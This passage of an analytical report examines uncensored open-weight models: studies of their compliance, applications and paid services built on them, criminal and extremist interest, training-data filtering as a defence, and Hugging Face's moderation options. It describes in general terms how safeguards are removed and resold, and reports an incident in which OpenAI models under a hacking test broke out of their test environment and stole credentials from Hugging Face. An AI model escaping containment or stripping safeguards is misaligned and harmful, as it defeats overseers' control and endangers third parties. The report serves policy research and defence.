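One of the five unmodified models, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%. The unmodified models complied more often with prompts that only certain governments regard as harmful, such as a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty. For prompts that asked directly for help with serious harm or fraud, compliance rose from almost nothing in the unmodified models to more than 75% in the modified ones. It rose least for prompts that asked for prejudiced content. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove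 safeguards care less about that kind of refusal.

Sokhansanj also classified 300 responses by hand to check the judge. GPT-5 matched 99.7% of these classifications on whether a model had complied, while Llama 3.3 matched only 68.3%. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, the study might have reported a very different compliance rate for the same responses.

Lin and colleagues' method is cruder, and it probably makes uncensored models look more restrained than they are. It counts a response as a refusal if it contains any of 227 phrases, which the researchers took from scripts that people use to delete refusals from training data. But a model may include one of these phrases in a warning and then answer the question anyway. The study's second measure suggests that this happened often. GPT-4o rated the responses for harm from 1 to 5, and the uncensored models averaged 4.24. If every response counted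 as a refusal had scored 1 and every other response had scored 5, the average would have been only 3.77. To reach 4.24, the supposed refusals must have averaged at least 2.5. The true compliance rate was therefore probably higher than 69.3%, and closer to Sokhansanj's figure.

The phrase list could also miss refusals, since a model trained on data without those phrases could refuse in other words. This is a smaller concern, because a model that did so often would not have an average harm score of 4.24.

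Of the 84 uncensored models, 48 were chosen at random, 12 for each of the four main methods of making them. The other 36 were models from which those 48 were made. Compressed copies are much rarer in this sample than in the full list, but this makes little difference because the averages for the four methods ranged only from 65.8% to 77.6%.

10a Labs writes that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests in Sokhansanj's test, citing the September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The article published in October gives 80.0%, which is the better figure to use. It does not explain the change, but the judges it compares include a Claude model that Anthropic released about two weeks after Sokhansanj submitted the preprint. Some of the scoring must therefore have been redone, which may account for the difference.

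Neither study shows that an uncensored model answers everything. In a more recent test by a pseudonymous developer, Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, the most compliant of twelve altered versions of one Google model scored 89.8% on 400 harmful prompts. Professionals may do better, since Anthropic's altered GLM-5.3 refused nothing in the tests that Stokel-Walker mentions. The models and prompts were different, so this is only weak evidence that expertise still improves the result.

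### What the counts can and cannot say about skill

The counts are good evidence for the lowest level of skill, which is using a finished model. Even the strictest count includes more than 3,000 originals that anyone could download, and the compliance tests show that explicitly labelled models usually behave as labelled.

The total matters less than which models have been modified, because extra versions of one popular model add little choice. Llama models account for 4,386 of Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories, and 41% of the 10a Labs entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. None of the three studies reports the share of current open-weight models that have at least one working uncensored version, which would be a more useful figure.

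The counts provide much less information about the people who remove safeguards. Sokhansanj interprets the concentration of downloads as a sign that producing reliable uncensored models takes technical expertise and resources. But mradermacher, the account with the most repositories, mainly compresses models that others have altered. Its popularity shows that users trust its files and find them convenient, but it is little evidence of how hard it is to remove refusals from a model.

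Growth in the number of originals could mean that beginners have started to make uncensored models, or that the same experienced people now make them faster. Counting accounts distinguishes these better than counting repositories, though one person can run several accounts and a team can share one. Researchers could also check what each new producer had published before, since a long record of training models rules out a beginner, while someone whose first public model is an abliterated Llama may be one.

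These counts omit modified models that people keep private. When removing safeguards took days of work, anyone who succeeded had a reason to share the result. If it takes ten minutes, people have less reason to upload their own copy or download someone else's. The public count could then level off or fall even as more people than ever remove safeguards.

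## What people build with modified models

The number of modified models on Hugging Face is weak evidence of how people use them. Applications are better evidence, because developers usually describe what their programs are for. 10a Labs therefore searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for the names of uncensored models and related keywords and topic tags. It found 44,705 candidates and kept 1,643 applications that include an uncensored model, use one by default or recommend one.

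General chatbots make up 37% of these applications, while cybersecurity tools and programs that process documents account for 16% each. Another 92 (about 6%) are for erotic role-play or stories, and the rest include programming aids and specialised tools. Most have hardly any following. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and these applications have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of roughly seven each. Some do reach people who would never install a program from GitHub, since 110 mention a chatbot version on the messaging app Telegram.

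### What "malicious" and "ambiguous" mean

10a Labs also sorted the applications by purpose. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the absence of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. As in its survey of models, a language model did the sorting and nobody checked the results.

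There was no category for harmless applications. A program that summarises contracts on a lawyer's laptop counts as ambiguous, because it could also summarise stolen contracts. But an application labelled ambiguous may still serve criminals. A fraudster can use a general chatbot to write to victims, and a developer with criminal customers has good reason to describe the product blandly. 10a Labs argues that even in the ambiguous cases, leaving out the safeguards was a deliberate choice. That is convincing for a program that advertises an uncensored model, but less so for one that only recommends such a model.

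"Explicitly malicious" is also broader than it sounds. The survey found 257 cybersecurity tools, 9 malware generators and the 92 erotic applications. Even if all of these counted as malicious, at least 53 of the 411 must have been something else, such as chatbots. The definition seems to cover legal but offensive content too.

In a smaller search, Lin and colleagues got a very different result. Two security professionals spent seven days reviewing 1,045 GitHub repositories and found 229 applications that run on uncensored models. They judged most of these benign and 14 malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or stories. One of the applications, HitlerGPT, imitates Hitler's speeches and writings. Its developer fine-tuned a small EleutherAI model that had no safeguards, much as Kilcher had done for GPT-4chan.

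| Survey | How the researchers searched | Applications | Classed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs, GitHub | Model names, application keywords, topic tags | 1,643 | 411 (25%) |
| Lin and colleagues, GitHub | Model names | 229 | 14 (6%) |
| Lin and colleagues, websites | Directories of AI services, including two for erotic chatbots | 52 | 43 (83%) |

The search terms probably explain part of the gap, because keyword searches find more of the applications that advertise a harmful purpose. The summary of Lin and colleagues' study mentions "hundreds of malicious applications", but the study's figures add up to 57.

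Researchers can also classify the same product differently. Lin and colleagues count a website run by WhiteRabbitNeo, a company that makes models for offensive security, among the malicious services. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* describes the same product as a tool for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission.

### Why Dolphin is so common

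Developers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs attributes the faster growth to Ollama, which made models much easier to install and had matured by then.

The choice of models supports this explanation. Hartford's Dolphin family, which is in Ollama's library, powers 499 applications, or 30% of the total. Models from huihui-ai, a prolific and widely copied producer, power only 109, though these include some popular projects and have more than a third of all the stars.

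Ease of installation helps explain why developers chose the models they did, but it is a weaker explanation for why they built so many more applications in 2025, because Ollama and Dolphin had both been available since 2023. Coding agents also spread in 2025, making all kinds of small programs quicker to write. 10a Labs did not compare its figures with the growth in applications that use ordinary models. If those applications also increased five- or sixfold, the rise would not reflect any special interest in uncensored models.

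Building an application on a modified model takes programming skills but no knowledge of how to remove safeguards. One developer published two tools, advertised for hacking and generating malware, that both run on an existing version of Dolphin. The developer supplied the instructions, the interface and the connections to other software.

### Websites that sell uncensored chat

Lin and colleagues also examined commercial services. They started with 853 websites that advertised uncensored AI and narrowed these down to 188 likely candidates. Using settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic, they could identify the models behind only 65 of these sites, 52 of which used at least one uncensored open-weight model.

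Of the 52 businesses, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 offered uncensored chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered erotic stories. Some offered more than one of these. About 71% listed ordinary or closed models, such as GPT-4o, alongside uncensored ones.

Eighteen of the services sold credits, 19 sold subscriptions and the rest were free. Lin and colleagues write that some appear to earn significant revenue, and give the example of Muah.AI, the role-play service that had renamed two Dolphin models. It had more than 14,000 active users, according to its Discord server, and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. But the researchers found only 183 accounts that mentioned paying, which leaves its revenue very uncertain. With everyone on the cheapest membership, Muah.AI would have taken in about $3,700 a month if those 183 accounts were all paying at the same time,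 and about $280,000 if all 14,000 users were.

Some of Muah.AI's users also wrote role-play scenarios involving child sexual abuse. The service forbade these and began to remove them, but some users found ways to disguise new ones.

Developers had released 25 of the 98 uncensored models under licences that forbade commercial use, but 25 of the 52 services used at least one of those models anyway.

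A service advertised as uncensored may not use a modified model. Kriminal.ai markets a subscription chatbot to cybercriminals and promises "no filters, no guardrails". In August 2026, researchers found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's AI company, according to Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. A month later, the security company Sophos found another uncensored service, Luciferus, for sale by subscription on a hacking forum. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that it could generate malware.

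### How criminals and extremists use them

Researchers have found more evidence of interest in such services than of success with them. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and two other universities, draws on 97,895 discussions about AI from cybercrime forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025. The researchers read several thousand of them. Forum members often asked for free access to "Dark AI", their name for chatbots sold without safeguards, and speculated about what it might do. But the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used it to learn hacking or build working tools. People who claimed to have developed one well-known service described it as just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

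By late 2024, forum members were also finding it harder to jailbreak commercial chatbots, and some began running open-weight models on their own machines. They found that these models were slower and weaker, and demanded a lot from their hardware. The researchers conclude that safeguards hinder inexperienced criminals.

Forum posts are limited as evidence because people who profit from a method may keep it to themselves. The researchers reply that anyone who could demonstrate gains would win status and customers, and that forum members did openly discuss where AI was helping them, such as in fraud and automated social media accounts. A stronger objection is that open-weight models have improved since most of these posts were written. In Anthropic's tests of September 2026, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Stokel-Walker found several modified models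 on Hugging Face, including versions of GLM-5.3, that their makers market specifically for offensive security.

There is less evidence about extremists. WYSU reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack in the United States. Nobody has published evidence that the claim was true or of which model was used. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, but that count covers AI tools of every kind, so it doesn't show that any of them involved a modified model.

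Attackers may often not need a modified model. When Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, 25 of which still had their safeguards, about a third of all responses gave real help with terrorist activity. Presenting a request as research raised the share of requests the models answered from 17% to 42%. The two modified models in the test answered 89% and 100% of requests.

The commentary accepts that terrorists usually prefer cheap, simple and familiar tools. It argues that a modified model on a private computer is such a tool, and adds that no provider can log its use or cut it off. This is a reasonable argument that terrorists might adopt modified models, but not evidence that they have. Even a model that complies with every request can't supply materials or accomplices, or make up for its user's incompetence.

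### Fiction, research and simulated attacks

Role-play and fiction seem to be much more common reasons for making these models than hacking. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of their 11,598 uncensored models for stated purposes and found 3,446 for erotic role-play, 2,369 for erotic stories, 413 for offensive cybersecurity, and 390 for medical advice or anatomy. They list all of these as "malicious functionalities", although a novelist or a medical student might have good reasons to want such a model. Most of the 11,598 are compressed copies, so the figures partly reflect what redistributors chose to repackage.

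Some professional work also requires a model that will produce harmful material on demand, including content moderation and security testing. Counterterrorism researchers use modified models to show officials what the models can do. NCITE (2026), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, took several to Capitol Hill on September 1, 2026, and showed congressional staff how an abliterated model could produce detailed plans for a terrorist attack. Such demonstrations make the risk vivid, but non-specialists can't easily tell whether a plan would work or only sounds confident.

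### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend and stole passwords and other credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent material from a log of more than 17,000 actions to leading commercial models to reconstruct the attack. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

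The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own computers. It helped them finish the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model there also let them analyze the log without sending the stolen credentials it mentioned outside the company.

The staff used the unmodified GLM-5.2 that Z.ai had released, with whatever refusals Z.ai had trained into it. The case supports keeping a capable open-weight model ready for emergencies, but it doesn't show that defenders need one without safeguards, because a modified model would have helped only if GLM-5.2 had refused too.

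Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew the broader conclusion that attackers don't respect guardrails and that defenders need the same capabilities (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models. The company was more cautious in its disclosure, adding that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

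Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own models. It had been testing their hacking abilities with their refusals reduced and its usual filters off, and they broke out of the test environment to steal the answers. The programmer simonw (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, found it infuriating that Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to investigate. The incident also shows that legitimate uses can be dangerous. OpenAI had a good reason to test models with fewer refusals, and it had far more resources for containing them than a hobbyist or a small security firm has.

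### Private use

Researchers can see public applications and websites that use modified models, but use on a home computer leaves no record with any company. 10a Labs also could not see private code or programs that people never shared. Researchers therefore miss both harmless private uses, such as writing a novel, and harmful ones, such as writing scam messages.

The scan of 175,108 Ollama installations by SentinelLABS and Censys provides rare data on private machines. At least 201 of the installations, about one in 870, used standard instructions that tell a model to ignore its safeguards. These instructions are prompts and do not change the model's weights, and the scan did not record what users asked the models. It also covered only machines left open to the internet. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so a user with something to hide would avoid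 detection by keeping the default setting.

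## What still takes skill

Most of the developers and businesses in the previous section used models that somebody else had altered, and never removed a safeguard themselves. A model is a file, so once one skilled person has removed its refusals and published the result, everyone else only has to find it. The skill a user needs depends mainly on whether someone has shared an altered model, and much less on how hard it was to make. Level 4 skills (using a finished model) may not be enough when nobody has shared a copy, or when the copy can't do what the user needs.

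### Why one upload can serve everyone

Suppose that k people know how to remove the safeguards of a new model, and that each of them has a probability p of doing it and publishing the result. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one altered copy appears is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each such person has a 5% chance of producing a copy, the chance that at least one appears is 40% with 10 people and 99.4% with 100. This assumes that producers decide independently, which isn't true in practice, since many prefer popular models and some won't bother if a copy already exists. Still, the formula shows how a tool such as Heretic can help people who never run it. If it raises the number of capable people from 10 to 100, a copy becomes almost certain, and everybody else can download it.

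The supply of uncensored models on Hugging Face depends heavily on a few people. 10a Labs found that 22 accounts had published nearly 1,100 original uncensored models, or 31% of all such models.

Finding one uncensored model is easier than finding them all. Lin and colleagues needed a special method because they wanted to identify every uncensored model among the huge number of models on Hugging Face, including the unlabelled ones. A user needs only one, and many producers put "uncensored" or "abliterated" in a model's name so that people will find it.

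### New models and unfamiliar designs

If an automatic tool fails on a new model with an unfamiliar design, someone has to adapt it or, if no published method works, devise a new method.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared newer models with their predecessors and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, writes in the CTC at West Point commentary that removal is uncertain for the largest models and often damages them. But he notes that people have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and that researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. An unfamiliar design may therefore only briefly delay users who are willing to wait.

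Microsoft's Phi models might still be hard to uncensor. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found that Phi's share of uncensored models fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's refusals are hard to remove, perhaps because its training for reasoning embeds them more deeply. This is a conjecture, because the figures only count repositories and none of the 20 modified models tested in the paper was a Phi. Phi's share may also have fallen because hobbyists preferred other models. Between the same two periods, Qwen's share rose from 16.6% to 32.1% and Gemma's from 4.2% to 11.9%.

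The lack of an altered Phi would not matter to most users. Someone who wants help with a violent thriller can use an altered Qwen or Gemma instead. A missing altered copy is an obstacle for people who need a particular model, for example because it handles a rare language well or is much more capable than the alternatives. They can wait for one, ask a producer for help or try a tool themselves.

### Experts who don't share and models too large to run

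Some people who can remove safeguards have reasons not to share the result. The company Abliteration sells access to its altered models but does not release their weights. Lermen and colleagues withheld theirs to prevent misuse, and a criminal group that had paid for a specialised model would not want to help its rivals. Secrecy lowers p in the formula, but it has to be nearly universal to prevent publication. If each of 100 capable people has only a 1% chance of publishing a model, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

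A published copy is also of little direct use to people who can't run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, far more than a home computer can handle. Hadley calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because anyone with enough machines could host an altered version and sell access to it. Customers would need no extra skill, but they would depend on a seller that could raise its prices, cut them off or keep records of their requests.

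### Telling a good copy from a bad one

Finished models vary a good deal in how often they comply. Sokhansanj's 20 modified models had an average compliance rate of 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of such models would score between 69% and 91%. A model at the bottom of that range would leave about 16 of the test's 50 prompts unanswered, and one at the top about 4.

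A user can't reliably predict how compliant a modified model will be from its size, compression or name. The second most compliant model was compressed to 5 bits, and the sixth had about 14 billion parameters, fewer than many that ranked below it. One DeepSeek model with "Uncensored" in its name refused less often than the original but still ranked in the lower half of the modified models. Several of the most compliant models came from producers who had combined abliteration with further fine-tuning, so a producer's expertise may still affect the quality.

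Severe damage was rare. Of the modified models' responses, 0.6% were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, such as endlessly repeated words, while the unmodified models produced neither. But the test did not check whether fluent answers were correct, so it can't establish Sokhansanj's conclusion that people can remove safeguards without giving up capability. A model can lose ability while still writing normally, as Labonne's did.

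The skill needed to notice a fault depends on the kind of fault.

| Fault | What the user notices | What it takes to detect |
|---|---|---|
| The model still refuses | Refusals | Trying a few requests |
| The model is badly damaged | Nonsense or empty answers | Trying a few requests |
| The model has lost some ability | Fluent answers that are sometimes wrong | Knowing the right answers, or comparing it with the original on a test |
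| The file contains malicious code | Often nothing | Security knowledge or a reliable scanner |
| The weights contain a hidden behaviour | Nothing until something triggers it | Specialist testing, which may still miss it |

A beginner can deal with the faults in the top two rows by deleting the file and downloading another. The other faults are harder to deal with because the model seems to work.

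Whether a downloaded model can carry malicious code depends partly on its file format. Early models often came in Python's binary formats, which can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. Since mid-2023, the most common format has been safetensors, which holds only data and which Sokhansanj describes as more secure. A safer format does not protect anyone who installs an unfamiliar program along with the model. It also cannot prevent backdoors, which are harmful behaviours trained into the weights and triggered by a particular word or situation. Casper and colleagues warn that models with long supply chains are more exposed to backdoors because any contributor can introduce one. Several of the people who handle an uncensored model may also be anonymous.

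Neither Sokhansanj nor 10a Labs checked uncensored models for malicious code or backdoors, so it is unknown how often the models carry them. Sokhansanj thinks users tend to choose accounts with established reputations. That is a sensible way to avoid broken files, but a trusted redistributor could unknowingly pass on a backdoor.

### A willing model may not know the answer

Removing refusals changes what a model is willing to answer. It does not add knowledge. The difference is easy to see in a simple equation:

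share of requests answered correctly = share answered × share of those answers that are correct

Suppose a model answers 10% of a set of harmful requests, and 60% of its answers are correct, so it correctly answers 6% of the requests. If someone removes its refusals so that it answers 90% of them, it correctly answers 54%. But if the model never learned the subject and only 5% of its answers are correct, it correctly answers 4.5% of the requests after the same change.

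Kimi K3 is an example of a model that will attempt attacks but has limited ability to carry them out. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its hacking skills with its safety training intact. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. One set of 41 tasks involved flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing there, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Removing any remaining refusals would hardly have helped, because the model lacked the ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the gap may come from distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one), but this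 is speculation.

Gaps in a model's knowledge are a particular problem for beginners. A model without refusals may answer confidently whether or not the answer is correct, and a beginner usually can't tell a correct procedure from an invented one. An expert can tell the difference but has less need of the model.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can create such gaps on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion word fragments each. The models had the same design, but some learned from data without material related to biological threats. For safety, the researchers used fairly harmless specialist knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous information.

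The filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for terms on a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. A small classifier then checked the rest and rejected those that were actually about the unwanted subject. The two stages together used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total.

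The models trained on filtered data did about as well on general tests as the model trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the unwanted knowledge, in which a model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on specialist texts for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this substantially throughout, whereas people can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those later safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

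The contrast with refusals makes sense because a model trained on filtered data still has to learn the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands, so they expect good training data to be the bottleneck. The specialist documents and test questions they borrowed had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and they did not release the documents their own filter removed. Filtering therefore shifts the skill an attacker needs from machine learning, which tools can largely automate, to knowledge of the dangerous subject.

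That barrier can be lower in practice. In GovAI's case study, an AI engineer with no biology training used a coding agent to weaken a similar protection in Evo 2. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without filtering, so it is unclear how much the filtering had achieved.

### Where filtering falls short

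A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about the unwanted subject. Adding a second safeguard after training prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages at the same time. The researchers add that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That is less reassuring if the model can search for and combine many passages that a beginner would not understand.

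The experiment also tested only small models, which were weaker than other open-weight models of their size and not trained as chatbots. The knowledge tests used multiple-choice questions, which are a poor measure of whether a model could help with laboratory work. Always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46% on the original version of the test, so the researchers removed questions that models could guess.

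Filtering training data does not always work. Casper and colleagues cite research in which it failed for narrow scientific topics, and another study in which it was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also leave open whether it could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. And since filtering has to happen before training, it can't help with models that people have already downloaded.

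Glarou and Jaggi (2026) later tested a stronger approach in *DETER*. They filtered medical texts out of the training data, then periodically used some of those texts during training to make the model worse at predicting them. They measured how much medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million word fragments, roughly the length of a short novel, while one with the added suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as much. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method may work better in larger ones, but they tested none above 1 billion parameters.

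The experiment behind the 0.10 million figure and *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering withstood 300 million, measured different things. The first measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which can improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style, while *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts. The models also differed in size and training, so the apparent contradiction does not show that either result is wrong. Claims about resistance depend heavily on what counts as recovery.

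### Restored knowledge can be shared too

If an expert restored a filtered model's knowledge and published the result, anyone could download it, just as they can download models without refusals. This is probably less likely than someone publishing a model without refusals, because fewer people have the necessary data and expertise, and most hobbyists who dislike refusals have no reason to spend months teaching a model about pathogens. If only five people could do it and each had a 1% chance of publishing, there would be about a 5% chance of a copy appearing.

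But users don't need a restored copy of a filtered model if another developer has released an equally capable model without filtering, because they can download an uncensored version of the unfiltered model instead. Filtering by one developer therefore offers little protection unless the developers of comparable open-weight models also filter.

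## 2026: Responses from hosting platforms, developers and lawmakers

It is too late to filter the training data of the thousands of uncensored models already online. The sites that host them, chiefly Hugging Face, are the first to decide what to do about them. Hugging Face's content policy bans models made for certain harmful purposes, but it is unclear whether removing a model's refusals counts as such a purpose.

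### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

The Hugging Face content policy in force in August 2026 is dated April 10, 2025. It allows the company to remove content, disable access to it, or suspend or close the account behind it, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the clauses most relevant to uncensored models, which ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code.

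The first of these clauses depends on purpose, so someone who removes a model's refusals in order to write crime fiction has not designed a hacking tool, even if the model will write malware when asked. The second could cover far more if a model "attempts" to generate malware merely by complying with a request for it.

Another clause requires users to take steps, before uploading anything, to minimise the risk that it could generate pro-terror material or material that sexually exploits children. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with publishing a model that answers almost anything. But ConductAtlas lists a clause on this subject as a duty of Australian users, so the requirement may not bind most uploaders.

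Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances. ConductAtlas points out that this clause sets no criteria, procedure or notice period. The company could therefore start removing abliterated models without rewriting its policy. Uploaders could complain or take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, but they would have few written standards to cite.

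So far Hugging Face has acted against individual models. In early October 2026, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations, Stokel-Walker reports. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, on a page where users must accept conditions before downloading. Other people's models marketed for attacks also stayed up, including one that its makers say they had tested on writing working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one model. If the name was the reason, uploaders can avoid removal by choosing blander names, and the platform loses a useful sign of their intent.

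Hugging Face has long preferred to intervene as little as possible. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), it promised to encourage users and uploaders to settle conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary". Similarly, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, whereas reporting a comment sends it to the moderation team. A public discussion suits a missing licence or a broken file, but is less suitable for a dangerous model because it may advertise the model to people who want it.

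Image-making tools provide more evidence about enforcement. In July 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined Spaces, which are browser-based applications hosted on Hugging Face. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any evidence of moderation. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain its reported view that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was not technically possible. The letter also cites the audit's finding that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a picture of a clothed woman.

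These were image tools, and most people who download a text model run it outside Hugging Face's site. But Hugging Face has more control over applications on its site than over downloaded files, so if it struggles to moderate the applications, it is unlikely to know how people use the files.

Hugging Face doesn't always remove material that others point out. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* identified models for making sexual images of celebrities, which the policy forbids, and the company removed only some of them. Automatic checks do little to catch models whose refusals have been removed. Australia's online safety regulator notes in its guide to Hugging Face that a partner company scans uploads for malicious code. An abliterated model can pass this scan because its weights are numbers, not code.

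### Audience warnings

Some uncensored models carry a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which shows visitors a notice before they see the model's page. Lin and colleagues found such a warning on 16.5% of the uncensored models they identified, or about 1,900 of 11,598. Anyone can click through the warning and download the model, and ConductAtlas describes the mechanism as a disclosure tool, "not a verified access control".

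The tag is also weak evidence about a model's safeguards. It fits the 2023 announcement's focus on users' consent to what they see. A model for erotic fiction may need the tag whether or not anyone altered its refusals, while an abliterated programming model may have no sexual content to warn about. The 16.5% figure would therefore be a poor measure of how much Hugging Face restricts uncensored models even if every publisher used the tag correctly.

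### Nvidia's agreement to buy the company

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), promises that the site will remain an open platform for models "from every model builder". He lists safety among the things that Nvidia's engineers could help improve, but does not mention uncensored models or the site's content policy.

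Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run and alter open-weight models, so it gains from a large and busy hub. But it needs government permission to export those chips, so it has more to lose from a scandal than a smaller company would.

### Five places where a platform could act

An uncensored model passes through several hands before it reaches a user, and a platform could intervene at any of them.

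| Point of intervention | Likely effect | Who else would lose | How people could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original uploads | Small once others have copied the model | Researchers who test defences on altered models | New accounts, other hubs |
| Large redistributors | Fewer easy-to-run versions for a time | People who rely on the same accounts for ordinary models | Other redistributors, automatic conversion |
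| Registries such as Ollama's library | Extra steps for beginners | Developers of harmless private applications | Loading files from Hugging Face |
| Removal tools | Slower arrival of altered versions of new models | Researchers who study refusals | Other code sites, private copies |
| Applications | Fewer ready-made harmful products | Few people, if the stated purpose is criminal | The developer's own website |

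**Original uploads.** Removing an original achieves little once others have copied it, as 10a Labs found, and a little arithmetic shows why. If a platform finds and removes each version of a model with probability r, the chance that at least one of n versions survives is

1 − rⁿ

Uncensored models have an average of 2.4 compressed copies besides the original, so n is 3.4. If the platform finds 90% of versions, the chance that at least one survives is about 30%. For the producer huihui-ai, whose models have more than nine copies each, it is about 67%. These figures assume that each removal is independent, but copies usually keep the original's name, so a moderator who finds one will probably find others. The formula also leaves out copies on other platforms and private computers, which matter more. Removal works best in the first hours, before anyone has made a copy.

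**Redistributors.** A platform could reach more than half of the compressed copies by dealing with three accounts. It could, for example, ask mradermacher to decline requests for uncensored models instead of closing the account. Closing RichardErkhov's account, which contains mostly ordinary models, would mainly hurt people who want those models for old hardware. The effect might also be temporary, since other accounts could take over the work.

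**Registries.** Ollama's library is probably where a small change would inconvenience most beginners. If Ollama dropped Hartford's Dolphin models, for example, existing installations would keep working, and new users could still load compatible files from Hugging Face. They would have to find a suitable file first, which is easy for a programmer but might put off someone who only knows how to pick a name from a list.

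GitHub could remove Heretic, but the program is small, many people have copies, and Weidmann is already preparing for platforms to restrict abliterated models. Removal would not affect models that have already been modified, though it might delay uncensored versions of new models that only inexperienced producers would have made. General tools such as MergeKit and the fine-tuning frameworks are harder to restrict. A hospital can use them to adapt a model just as someone else can use them to remove refusals, and a ban would mostly affect people with no interest in uncensored models.

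Purpose is easiest to see in applications. A moderator has much stronger grounds to act against a program that its developer advertises for fraud than against a file of model weights. But a platform could not simply delete everything the 10a Labs survey classed as malicious, because some of it is probably legal. Removing an application would also leave the underlying model available to other developers.

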